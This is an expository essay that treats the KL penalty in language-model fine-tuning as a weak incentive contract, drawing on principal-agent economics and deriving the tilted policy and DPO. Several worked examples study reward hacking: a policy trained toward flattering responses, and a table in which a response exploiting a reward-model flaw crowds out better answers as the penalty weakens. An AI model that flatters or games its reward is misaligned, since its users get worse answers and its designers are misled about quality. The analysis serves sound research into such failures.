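# KL-regularized policy optimization as a weak incentive contract

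## The linear contract and the KL penalty

KL-regularized policy optimization trains a language model to give responses that score well on some measure of quality, but subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model departs from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a number that the designer chooses. Economists study a similar choice, in which an employer who sees only an imperfect measure of an employee's work has to decide how tightly to tie pay to that measure. Many employers tie it loosely or not at all, and a heavy KL penalty looks much like tying pay loosely to measured performance.

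### Paying on a measure

Suppose a school district wants pupils to read, calculate, reason, write well and stay curious. It cannot observe most of this, but it has standardized test scores. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the question, then controversial, of whether to pay teachers more when scores rise. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill the narrow skills on the test at the expense of creative thinking and written and spoken expression. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the opponents are right under certain conditions.

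Some teachers went beyond drilling and cheated. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a case in Atlanta that followed the introduction of test-based incentives. An investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Courts convicted 11 teachers of racketeering in 2015. Holmström thinks the debate over such schemes is less about cheating than about less visible costs such as teaching to the test.

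Economists call the employer the principal and the employee the agent. What the principal wants is the true value, V. What she can measure and pay for is the proxy reward, R. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed sum F plus a constant rate b for each unit of the measure:

pay = F + b × R

The rate b is the slope of the contract, also called its incentive intensity. If a teacher earns $50,000 plus $200 for every point her class's average score rises, the slope is $200 per point. A fixed wage has a slope of zero.

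An agent who works to raise the measure gives up time, puts up with tedium, and passes over the more interesting lesson she could have taught. Her effort cost, C, is the burden of acting differently from how she would act with no incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to some limit, so an agent can still be working when C is zero. For example, they assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking even on a fixed wage.

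The agent then chooses whatever makes F + bR − C largest. F is the same whatever she does, so it can affect whether she takes the job but not how she does it. In the simplest version, which Holmström sets out in his lecture, she raises her effort until its marginal cost equals the slope b. If effort e adds e points to the measure and costs her e²/2, she chooses e = b, so doubling the slope doubles the effort. A noisy measure also makes her pay risky, which affects the principal's choice of b but not the agent's choice of e once b is set. "Effort" here means any costly action, including actions the principal would not want.

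A contract with a steep slope gives high-powered incentives, and one with a shallow slope gives low-powered incentives. The terms come from the economist Oliver Williamson. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he defined high-powered incentives by the case of someone who keeps the net revenue that her own efforts influence, as the owner of a small business does. If R is profit, her contract has a slope of one. His examples of low-powered incentives include salaries and cost-plus contracts, in which a buyer reimburses a supplier's costs.

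Williamson observed that incentives are generally weaker inside firms than in markets. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast food as an example. The owner of a franchised restaurant pays the chain at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and keeps the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

A firm can deliberately choose a contract with a low slope, even where a steep one is available. Williamson imagined a company that buys out a supplier, keeps the former owner on as manager, and promises him the division's net receipts. He no longer owns the machines, so he runs them hard and skimps on maintenance. The company now controls the accounts and can shrink his receipts by changing internal prices or reassigning costs. Each side can distort the number that determines his pay, and paying him a salary instead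 removes much of the temptation. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, go further and treat the weak incentives of firms as purposeful, because people whose pay doesn't depend on their own unit's profit are readier to cooperate when plans have to change.

### Training on a measure

A language model's policy is the probability distribution it defines over possible responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the starting model, and the penalty discourages departures from it. The proxy reward is now a score for each response, often from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. The true value is what the designers want from the responses, which the score captures imperfectly.

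The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy (KL distance, or K) is easiest to see with two outcomes. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, one plain and one flattering, and let the reference policy give each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the flattering response 0.9 and the plain one 0.1. For each response, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average the two results using the new probabilities as weights:

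K = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL distance is measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. Exchanging the roles of the two policies in this example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, so KL distance is not a distance in the strict sense. A policy that flattered every time would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from the reference policy. If the reference policy had flattered only 1 percent of the time, that distance would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The KL penalty is therefore large for making common a response that the reference policy rarely gives, and infinite for giving any probability to a response to which the reference policy gives none.

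The training objective is to make the following as large as possible:

E[R] − β × K

Here E[R] is the average proxy reward under the trained policy, and β, the KL coefficient, is the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the flattering response earns a reward of 1 and the plain one earns 0. With β at 0.5, staying at the reference policy scores 0.5, flattering 90 percent of the time scores 0.716, and always flattering scores 0.653. With β at 0.1, flattering 90 percent of the time scores 0.863 and always flattering scores 0.931, so always flattering is now the best of the three. If the designers wanted plain answers, lowering β has produced a worse policy.

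*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective in this form, averaged over prompts. The reference policy is often a model that has just been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. There are far too many possible responses to list, so implementations commonly estimate the penalty for each token (a word or a piece of one) from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to that token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

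### What the penalty was for

The idea of maximizing reward while penalizing divergence from a prior policy comes from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to fine-tuning networks that generate sequences. One of their networks had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note, but its tunes wandered. They trained a copy with rewards for following rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the original. They used the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real music and to keep its output varied. They also distrusted the reward, because hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a tune good. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

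Three years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same penalty to a large pretrained language model with a reward learned from people. The OpenAI group started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, asked labelers to pick the best of four responses, and trained a reward model on the choices. They used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores were meaningful. In the tasks where the policy had to continue a story in a given style, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and relevant. When the group rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

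The last of those reasons suggests that the penalty does more than weaken the incentive. The reference policy was supplying part of the true value, as a teacher on a fixed wage supplies some of the teaching that no test measures. But the penalty could not correct a reward that favored bad outputs. In one run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the resulting model stayed close to natural language but was optimized for the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that kind of text.

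The purpose of the KL penalty is still open to interpretation. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls its motivation "not widely understood" and proposes reading training with the penalty as a form of Bayesian inference. Roughly, the reference policy is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence. A contract reading would be another interpretation of the same formula and need not conflict with the Bayesian one.

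### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | True value: what the employer or designer wants |
| R | Proxy reward: the measure that pay or training depends on |
| F | Fixed part of pay |
| b | Slope of the linear contract |
| C | Effort cost |
| K | KL distance of the trained policy from the reference policy, in nats |
| β | KL coefficient: the price per nat in the training objective |
| λ | Inverse temperature, 1/β |

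The sources use some of these letters differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom write α for the slope and β for the fixed part of pay, as does Holmström. Their β is the one number in the contract that doesn't affect how the agent works, whereas β in training affects almost everything. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, a survey of the field, uses α for the rate and b for the fixed wage. In machine learning, Jaques and colleagues write c where later work has β, and Ziegler and colleagues write R for the reward after subtracting the penalty. Here R always means the reward before any penalty.

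The inverse temperature λ is meaningful only when the scale of the reward is fixed, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the reference policy.

### Two questions

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. They prove, under their assumptions, that a system whose evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality will underinvest in the rest. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among those dimensions but is not penalized for moving away from a starting policy, so their result does not show what the KL penalty corresponds to in contract theory.

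Dividing the training objective by β does not change which policy is best. It gives λE[R] − K, where λ = 1/β and K is the KL distance. Jaques and colleagues originally wrote the objective this way, with 1/c multiplying the reward. An agent under a linear contract maximizes bR − C, where b is the contract's slope and C is the cost of effort. If KL distance can stand in for effort cost, λ plays the role of b, and a high β would be a low-powered incentive. The best policy also has a known formula, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of λR. The shared form is a modest finding, and the larger question is whether the reasons employers choose a low slope also determine how high a designer should set β.

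The other question is whether the KL distance K measures optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy reward. If so, K could be used to detect overoptimization, the range in which more proxy reward goes with less true value, for any method of selection. This includes methods with no KL penalty, and so no β, such as best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

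In practice, the coefficient β does not reliably determine the KL distance K. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. For some experiments they therefore set a target distance and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2 percent per update when K was above the target and lowering it when K was below. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, while two summarization tasks kept fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03. The KL distance also did not determine how much reward a policy earned. In a test with a known reward, policies trained for the usual 2 million samples scored well below the estimated best possible at the same KL distance, and longer training closed most of the gap.

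## The exact match: an agent who pays in KL divergence

KL distance can stand in for effort cost exactly when an agent's work consists of choosing probabilities. Imagine a clerk who answers letters from customers. With no bonus she follows her habits and gives response y with probability q(y). She can switch to any other set of probabilities p(y), but every nat of KL distance between the new set and her habits costs her c dollars' worth of trouble. Her employer scores each response with the proxy reward R and pays her F + bR. She then chooses the probabilities that make this as large as possible:

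F + b × E[R] − c × KL(p‖q)

Here KL(p‖q) is the KL distance K, the sum over all responses of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)).

### The clerk's best policy

Her probabilities have to sum to one, so she can make one response more common only by making others rarer. Each unit of probability she adds to response y brings in bR(y) of expected pay and raises her effort cost at the rate c × [ln(p(y)/q(y)) + 1]. If pay minus cost were higher at the margin for one response than for another, she would gain by moving a little probability across. At her best policy the margin is therefore the same number, m, for every response:

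bR(y) − c × ln(p(y)/q(y)) − c = m

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(bR(y)/c) / Z

where Z is the sum over all responses of q(y) × exp(bR(y)/c), which makes the probabilities add up to one. The fixed payment F has dropped out. Every response in her habits keeps some probability, because ln(p(y)/q(y)) falls without limit as p(y) approaches zero, and the last sliver is always worth keeping.

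Setting b to 1 and c to β turns the clerk's problem into the training objective, E[R] − βK, plus a constant. The solution is the tilted policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β) = exp(λR) and rescales. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training image-and-text models, derives it the same way, with one condition for each response. The formula applies to each prompt separately, with its own Z.

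In the earlier example, a model gave a plain and a flattering response half the time each, and flattery earned a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the weight on flattery is multiplied by e², or about 7.39, while the weight on the plain response does not change. The best policy therefore flatters 88.1 percent of the time. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is 0.717, compared with 0.716 for flattering 90 percent of the time.

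The conditions on the margin only locate a candidate. To show that no other policy beats it, write p* for the tilted policy and use its formula to eliminate q(y) from the clerk's objective. Leaving out F, which never matters, the result is

b × E[R] − c × KL(p‖q) = c × ln Z − c × KL(p‖p*)

The first term on the right is the same for every p. KL distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So p* is the unique best choice, and any other policy falls short by exactly c times its KL distance from p*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way. In the flattery example, c is 0.5 and a policy that always flatters is 0.127 nats from the best one, so its score of 0.653 falls short by 0.063.

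The remaining condition is that Z be finite, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states explicitly. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this holds automatically when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman also derives the optimum without calculus, from the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

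Researchers have arrived at this formula many times. Dymetman traces it through several fields, though not economics. Statistical physicists know the tilted policy as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as its temperature. In control theory, Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen independently reached related results in the mid-2000s. Brian Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for a uniform reference policy, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it.

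The clerk's best policy and the best trained policy are identical, but a real training run may stop short of its optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that widely used algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. The network may also be unable to represent the tilted policy. In either case, the shortfall formula gives the resulting gap in the objective as β times the trained policy's KL distance from the tilted policy. Ziegler and colleagues' undertrained runs had such a gap.

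### Which number is the slope?

Taken literally, the correspondence assigns the parts as follows.

| Linear contract | KL-regularized training |
|---|---|
| The agent's habits, q | Reference policy |
| Slope, b | Scale of the reward |
| Cost per nat, c | KL coefficient, β |
| Ratio, b/c | Inverse temperature, λ |
| Fixed pay, F | Any constant added to the reward |

So β sets the penalty per unit of effort. A designer who lowers β leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the penalty for departing from the reference policy. An employer who wants the same change in behavior would normally have to raise b, because the employer can't set how much the clerk dislikes changing her habits.

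The two moves have the same effect because b and c appear in the formula only as the ratio b/c. A clerk with a bonus of $1 per point and a cost of $0.50 per nat behaves the same as one with a bonus of $200 and a cost of $100. If an observer knows that either clerk used to flatter half the time and now flatters 88.1 percent of the time, he can calculate that b/c times the difference in reward is ln(0.881/0.119), or about 2. He can't work out b and c separately, however long he watches her.

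For the same reason, 1/β is the slope only on a fixed reward scale. If β is 0.1 and scores run from 0 to 1, training multiplies the odds of a top-scoring response against a bottom-scoring one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If scores run from 0 to 10, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. Once the scale is fixed, the usual language is accurate. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/β the "reward strength" and models the language model as a follower that best-responds to whoever supplies the reward.

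Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also treat β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the starting model. Their Bayesian reading of the formula uses the same arithmetic as the clerk's, but they concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. Contract theory offers more, with a large body of work on how steep a contract's slope should be.

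Korbak and colleagues also identify a use for the KL penalty that has no obvious counterpart in employment. When β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They argue that this would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model that always produced one text would have lost its variety and its ability to express uncertainty. A designer may therefore want a positive β even when the proxy has no flaw, whereas an employer with a perfect measure of performance would be glad if effort were no burden to the worker.

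### The same agent in contract theory

In the standard economics textbook model, an agent chooses one number, how hard to work, and the outcome depends on that effort and on chance. A flexible agent chooses the whole probability distribution over outcomes, at a cost that depends on the distribution. The clerk is a flexible agent with a KL cost. Economists had studied flexible agents long before anyone fine-tuned a language model.

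An early case appears in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987), which gave economists a reason to take linear contracts seriously. *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) restates its one-period model. A risk-averse agent directly chooses the probabilities of a finite list of profit levels, at a personal cost that can be any smooth, strictly convex function of those probabilities. The employer attaches a payment to each profit level. When the same period repeats many times, the best overall contract repeats the best one-period contract, so total pay is the sum, over all profit levels, of each level's payment multiplied by the number of times that level occurred.

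Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent therefore faces pay that is linear in counts of outcomes, which is a weaker condition than pay that is linear in profit. Hellwig and Schmidt stress that, in the repeated model, two periods with a profit of one need not earn the same as one period with a profit of zero and one with a profit of two. They recover approximate linearity in profit by assuming that the employer sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy profits unnoticed. Training on any reward model is linear in the weaker sense, since each response has a score and the scores add up. The clerk's contract is likewise linear in R, which can be any function of the response.

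Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result that simple contracts are optimal partly to the agent's wide range of options, which lets the agent exploit complicated, nonlinear pay schemes. Hellwig and Schmidt object that much of the 1987 analysis involves no such manipulation. Linearity in counts comes from the repetition and the form of the agent's preferences, and manipulation matters only in the version where the employer sees an aggregate.

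*Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) uses the KL cost. The agent may be tempted both to slacken and to take excessive risks. The model can represent both temptations because the agent chooses a distribution, including its average and its spread. A model with a single effort level cannot. In *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, Krähmer (2026) describes Hebert's cost functions as divergences from a reference distribution, with KL as a special case.

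Hebert finds that the variance of the payoff promised to investors summarizes the welfare loss from both temptations, and he uses this result to argue for debt contracts. With a KL cost, the shortfall formula above also makes the loss approximately proportional to this variance. Suppose the agent hands over an amount s that can vary with the outcome and keeps the rest. If s is small, her chosen distribution lies about Var(s)/(2c²) nats from the efficient one, and multiplying by c gives a loss of about Var(s)/(2c). A constant s, such as the fixed payment F, has no variance and causes no loss.

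Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, instead start from the axiom that merging outcomes for which the principal pays the same does not change the cost of effort. They obtain contracts in closed form for a family of costs that satisfy it. The tilted policy illustrates the axiom in the KL case, because two responses with equal rewards receive the same multiplier and their relative frequency stays the same as in the reference policy. If a reward model gives the same score to a true answer and a false one, and the reference policy gives the true answer three times as often as the false one, the tilted policy does too, at every value of β.

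### Reading the pay from the behavior

Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, pose the general problem. Their agent can choose any distribution of output over a given range, and the cost can be any convex function smooth enough to have a marginal cost for each output. They ask which wage schemes would lead the agent to choose a particular target distribution. The answer is a condition on each output separately:

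utility of the wage at x = marginal cost of x at the target + a constant

The equality holds for every output the agent produces. For an output outside the target, the wage must be no more than the amount the equality would give. If the condition failed for some pair of outputs, the agent would shift a little probability from one to the other.

With the clerk's KL cost, the marginal cost of response y is c × ln(p(y)/q(y)), up to a constant. If a dollar is worth the same to her at any income, the condition becomes

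pay for y = c × ln(p(y)/q(y)) + a constant

Now take the tilted policy, p(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y)/β)/Z, and solve it for the reward:

R(y) = β × ln(p(y)/q(y)) + β × ln Z

This is the same equation, with β in place of c and β ln Z as the constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a widely used training method, DPO, on it. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, so it can fit the policy directly to human comparisons without a separate reward model.

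It works because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(y₁) − R(y₂)]))

Z is a sum over every possible response, so estimating it takes too much computation. But β ln Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in their rewards. The difference then depends only on the policy being trained, the reference policy and β, and the designer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO did at least as well as existing methods in tests of sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

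In contract terms, DPO infers a pay schedule from the behavior it would induce. Suppose a policy flatters 90 percent of the time and its reference policy flatters half the time. At β = 0.5, the reward for flattery must exceed the reward for plainness by 0.5 × ln 9, or 1.10. At β = 0.1, the same behavior implies a gap of 0.22. As with b/c, the behavior determines only a ratio, here the reward gap divided by β, which is ln 9. The analyst has to supply β to calculate the gap itself.

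Human comparisons can fix the reward's scale, however. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the higher-reward response about 73 percent of the time when the reward gap is 1, and about 88 percent when it is 2. This defines a unit of reward in terms of people's choices, so the slope 1/β has a definite meaning.

In both fields, the desired behavior determines the reward or wage only up to a constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Georgiadis and colleagues find that the target distribution determines the wage scheme up to a constant. In their model, wages cannot be negative, which limits how low the constant can be. Training has no such rule, so the constant can be anything.

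The equation can also be solved for the reward that produces a desired behavior. Georgiadis and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness assumption, for every distribution there is a contract that implements it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* applies the same idea to training by defining a reward that is positive for outputs the reference policy produces less often than the target does, and negative for outputs it produces more often. With that reward, the tilted policy is the target. Under a KL penalty, the target must give some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, since only an infinitely negative reward would eliminate one.

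Nearly any policy is therefore optimal for some reward. The reward recovered from a policy explains its behavior on the assumption that training succeeded, so it can't be used to test whether training succeeded.

In the older theory, an employer pays well for outcomes that are good evidence of hard work. A flexible agent can change the relative likelihood of any outcomes at will, so no fixed pattern of outcomes indicates hard work. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that pay instead reimburses the agent for the marginal cost of each outcome. With a KL cost, the reimbursement for outcome y is c times ln p(y) − ln q(y).

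Not all of their main results carry over. They prove that wages rise with output by assuming that a distribution shifted toward higher output always costs more. KL distance violates this assumption, since a clerk who abandoned her habits to give only her worst response would incur a KL cost even though her output had fallen. The condition on each output still holds, because its derivation requires only a smooth cost and an agent who can adjust probabilities near the target.

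Risk aversion matters too. In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, a clerk with a KL cost would tilt her habits by the utility of her pay, so an extra $100 would count for less if she already earned a lot. The match with training is exact for a risk-neutral clerk, or for any clerk if R measures utility instead of money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 condition, as restated by Hellwig and Schmidt, is consistent with this. As risk aversion goes to zero, the payment for an outcome becomes the total cost of effort, plus the marginal cost of that outcome, minus the average marginal cost. With the KL cost, this payment equals c × ln(p(y)/q(y)), with no added constant. Average pay is then cK, which just covers the cost of the clerk's effort.

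### Responding to a steeper slope

Raising λ moves probability toward responses that score above the current average. Differentiating the tilted policy shows how fast:

dp(y)/dλ = p(y) × (R(y) − E[R])

Multiplying by R(y) and adding over all responses gives the effect on the average reward:

dE[R]/dλ = E[R²] − (E[R])² = Var(R)

This is the variance of the reward under the current policy. A steeper slope has little effect when the policy's responses all earn about the same reward, however large, and a large effect when some score well and others badly. Two prompts with the same β can therefore end at very different KL distances.

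The same calculation gives dK/dλ = λ × Var(R), so an extra unit of average reward takes λ nats at the margin, which cost c × b/c = b dollars. Like the textbook agent, the clerk stops where the marginal cost of raising her average score equals the slope b.

A flexible agent on a linear contract can always be described as choosing a single number, the average reward E[R]. Dymetman shows that, of all the distributions with a given average reward, the tilted policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. The clerk's choice is therefore equivalent to picking a target for E[R] and reaching it with the least effort cost. Her effort cost is then a function of that target, and the function's shape depends on how reward is distributed under her habits.

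A bell curve gives the textbook case exactly. Suppose that R is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean μ and variance σ². Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean and leaves its variance alone:

E[R] = μ + λσ²

K = λ²σ²/2

If the clerk shifts the mean by e, her effort cost cK is c × e²/(2σ²), and she chooses e = bσ²/c. When c = σ², the cost is e²/2 and she chooses e = b, as in the simplest linear contract in Holmström's lecture.

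The clerk could reshape the whole distribution, but a linear payment led her to move only its average. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 paper reaches the same result with a continuous-time model in which the agent controls the drift of randomly fluctuating quantities. The solution is the same as if the agent controlled only the mean of a normal distribution and the employer had to use a linear contract.

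Hellwig and Schmidt's reconstruction makes the resemblance closer. They derive the continuous-time model from one with many short periods, which requires them to introduce a reference distribution that the original paper leaves unspecified. The agent's choices are small departures from this distribution, and for small departures, KL distance is approximately half the sum of (p(y) − q(y))²/q(y), which is again quadratic.

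The normal case may also explain a result that Korbak and colleagues leave as a puzzle. They report that Bai and colleagues, in a 2022 experiment, found average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of KL distance during training, and say that the Bayesian reading does not yet explain this. Eliminating λ from the two formulas above gives the same square-root relationship, E[R] − μ = σ√(2K). This explanation assumes that the reward is normally distributed and that the policy stays close to a tilted one throughout training, and neither is guaranteed.

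Rewards need not follow a bell curve. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer 40 percent of the time, an adequate one 50 percent and a good one 9 percent, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 respectively that match their true value. The remaining 1 percent of responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and receive a reward of 4, although their true value is −2.

With λ at 1, the four weights are 0.40 × 1, 0.50 × 2.718, 0.09 × 7.389 and 0.01 × 54.60. They add up to 2.970. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

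| λ | Poor (R = 0, V = 0) | Adequate (R = 1, V = 1) | Good (R = 2, V = 2) | Exploit (R = 4, V = −2) | E[R] | Var(R) | E[V] | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.534 | 0.159 | 0.048 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.458 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.768 | 3.42 | 1.19 | −1.19 | 3.18 |

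At λ = 0.5, the exploit is nearly five times as common as it was, but it is still rare, and the shift from poor answers to good ones outweighs it. At λ = 1, the exploit appears in 18 percent of responses, and the average true value is below its starting level. At λ = 2, the policy produces little else, although the average reward has risen at every step.

A textbook agent with the same starting variance would have responded much less. Its Var(R) would have stayed at 0.50, so E[R] would have reached only 0.97, 1.22 and 1.72 in the last three rows, and K only 0.06, 0.25 and 1.00. The quadratic approximation is decent at λ = 0.5 but useless at λ = 2. The exploit causes the difference. As a rare response with an extreme score becomes more common, it raises the variance, which makes the policy more sensitive to the next increase in λ. The variance peaks at about 2.0 near λ = 1.4 and then falls,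 because less and less probability remains on other responses to shift to the exploit. E[R] cannot exceed 4 and K cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, at any λ.

The average true value is highest near λ = 0.5. But the formula for the policy doesn't include V, so an agent who followed her incentives perfectly would pass that point with no sign in her pay that anything had gone wrong.

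## What sets the best slope and the best KL coefficient

An agent cannot tell from her pay when a steeper slope has begun to do harm, so the principal has to allow for that harm in advance. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how, using a model in which the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. Her efforts create value for the principal and affect one or more performance measures. Each measure also contains random error, and the agent dislikes uncertain pay.

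The best slope maximizes the joint surplus, which is the true value of the work minus the agent's effort cost and the burden of the risk she bears. Pay cancels out because the agent receives whatever the principal pays. The agent's costs count even if the principal is entirely selfish, since total pay has to cover them or she won't take the job.

### Risk

Start with one task. Effort e adds e to both the measure and the true value and costs e²/2, so the agent chooses e = b. If the random error has variance σ², her pay has variance b²σ². In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model she would give up rb²σ²/2 to be rid of that uncertainty, where r is her degree of risk aversion. The surplus is

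b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2

A slightly steeper slope buys effort that is worth 1 and costs her b at the margin. It also adds rσ²b to the burden of risk. The principal should stop where 1 − b = rσ²b, which gives

b = 1/(1 + rσ²)

If rσ² is 1, the best slope is one half. A risk-neutral agent should have a slope of 1 and bear the full consequences of her work, like Williamson's small-business owner. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the formula for any smooth effort cost, which multiplies rσ² by the rate at which marginal cost rises. An agent whose marginal cost rises quickly responds little to incentives, so the same amount of risk produces less effort.

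With several tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives all the slopes at once:

b = (I + rC″Σ)⁻¹v

In this formula, b lists the slope for each measure, and v lists what an extra unit of each effort is worth. I is the identity matrix, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors. C″ describes how quickly the marginal cost of each task rises when the agent does more of that task or of any other. If the tasks don't interact and the errors are independent, the formula splits into separate one-task formulas, and the principal can choose each slope independently.

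Economists usually test the risk explanation by checking whether incentive pay is weaker in more uncertain environments. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) argues that the evidence is weak. The explanation is also little help in choosing β. Training maximizes average reward, so the policy behaves like a risk-neutral agent, which would get a slope of 1 if it had a single task.

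### Misdirected effort

The other reason for a low slope applies even if the agent is not risk-averse. The teacher's pupils take tests that cover basic skills but not higher-order thinking. With no bonus for higher-order thinking, she teaches it only until more would become a burden. If test scores then raise her pay, she puts more effort into basic skills, so teaching higher-order thinking becomes a burden sooner and she does less of it.

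Let s be the amount of higher-order teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. If a unit of basic skills is worth v₁ and a unit of higher-order thinking is worth v₂, the bonus really buys v₁ − sv₂ per unit. With no risk aversion, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to exactly that:

b = v₁ − sv₂

When v₁ = 1 and s = 0.5, the best slope is 0.5 if higher-order thinking is also worth 1, and zero if it is worth 2. If it is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which is a fine for high scores. A teacher can usually lower her pupils' scores without effort, and a fine would only encourage her to do that, so the best slope in practice is again zero. More accurate tests of basic skills would not change these slopes. But if the two kinds of teaching helped each other, so that s was −0.5, the best slope would be above 1.

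Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not qualities such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor entirely neglects the unmeasured part, that an hour of work tires him equally however he spends it, and that he is content to work some number of hours without a bonus.

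On a fixed fee, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides his hours between speed and care, so he may as well follow the homeowner's wishes. With even a small bonus for speed, every hour of care costs him money, so he gives all his time to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best slope is therefore zero, even if he is risk neutral. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, they think because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

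The result depends on the contractor being willing to work some hours without a bonus. If he disliked every hour, he would do nothing for a fixed fee, so there would be no care for a bonus to crowd out. Most earlier models assumed that agents do nothing without an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this assumption is harmless when there is one task but can matter a great deal when there are several.

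For a language model, the counterpart of unpaid work is whatever the reference policy already does well. A reference policy that produced random characters would have no abilities to preserve, so the case for a high KL coefficient β is stronger when the reference policy is good, especially at things the reward model misses.

An employer's choice of whom to hire is somewhat like the choice of a reference policy. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean toward the poorly measured parts of the job. The firm can then offer steep incentives for the well-measured parts and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the rest. By the same reasoning, a better reference policy could justify a lower β, if its good habits held up under a strong reward. The contractor's habits were so fragile because he was indifferent between tasks.

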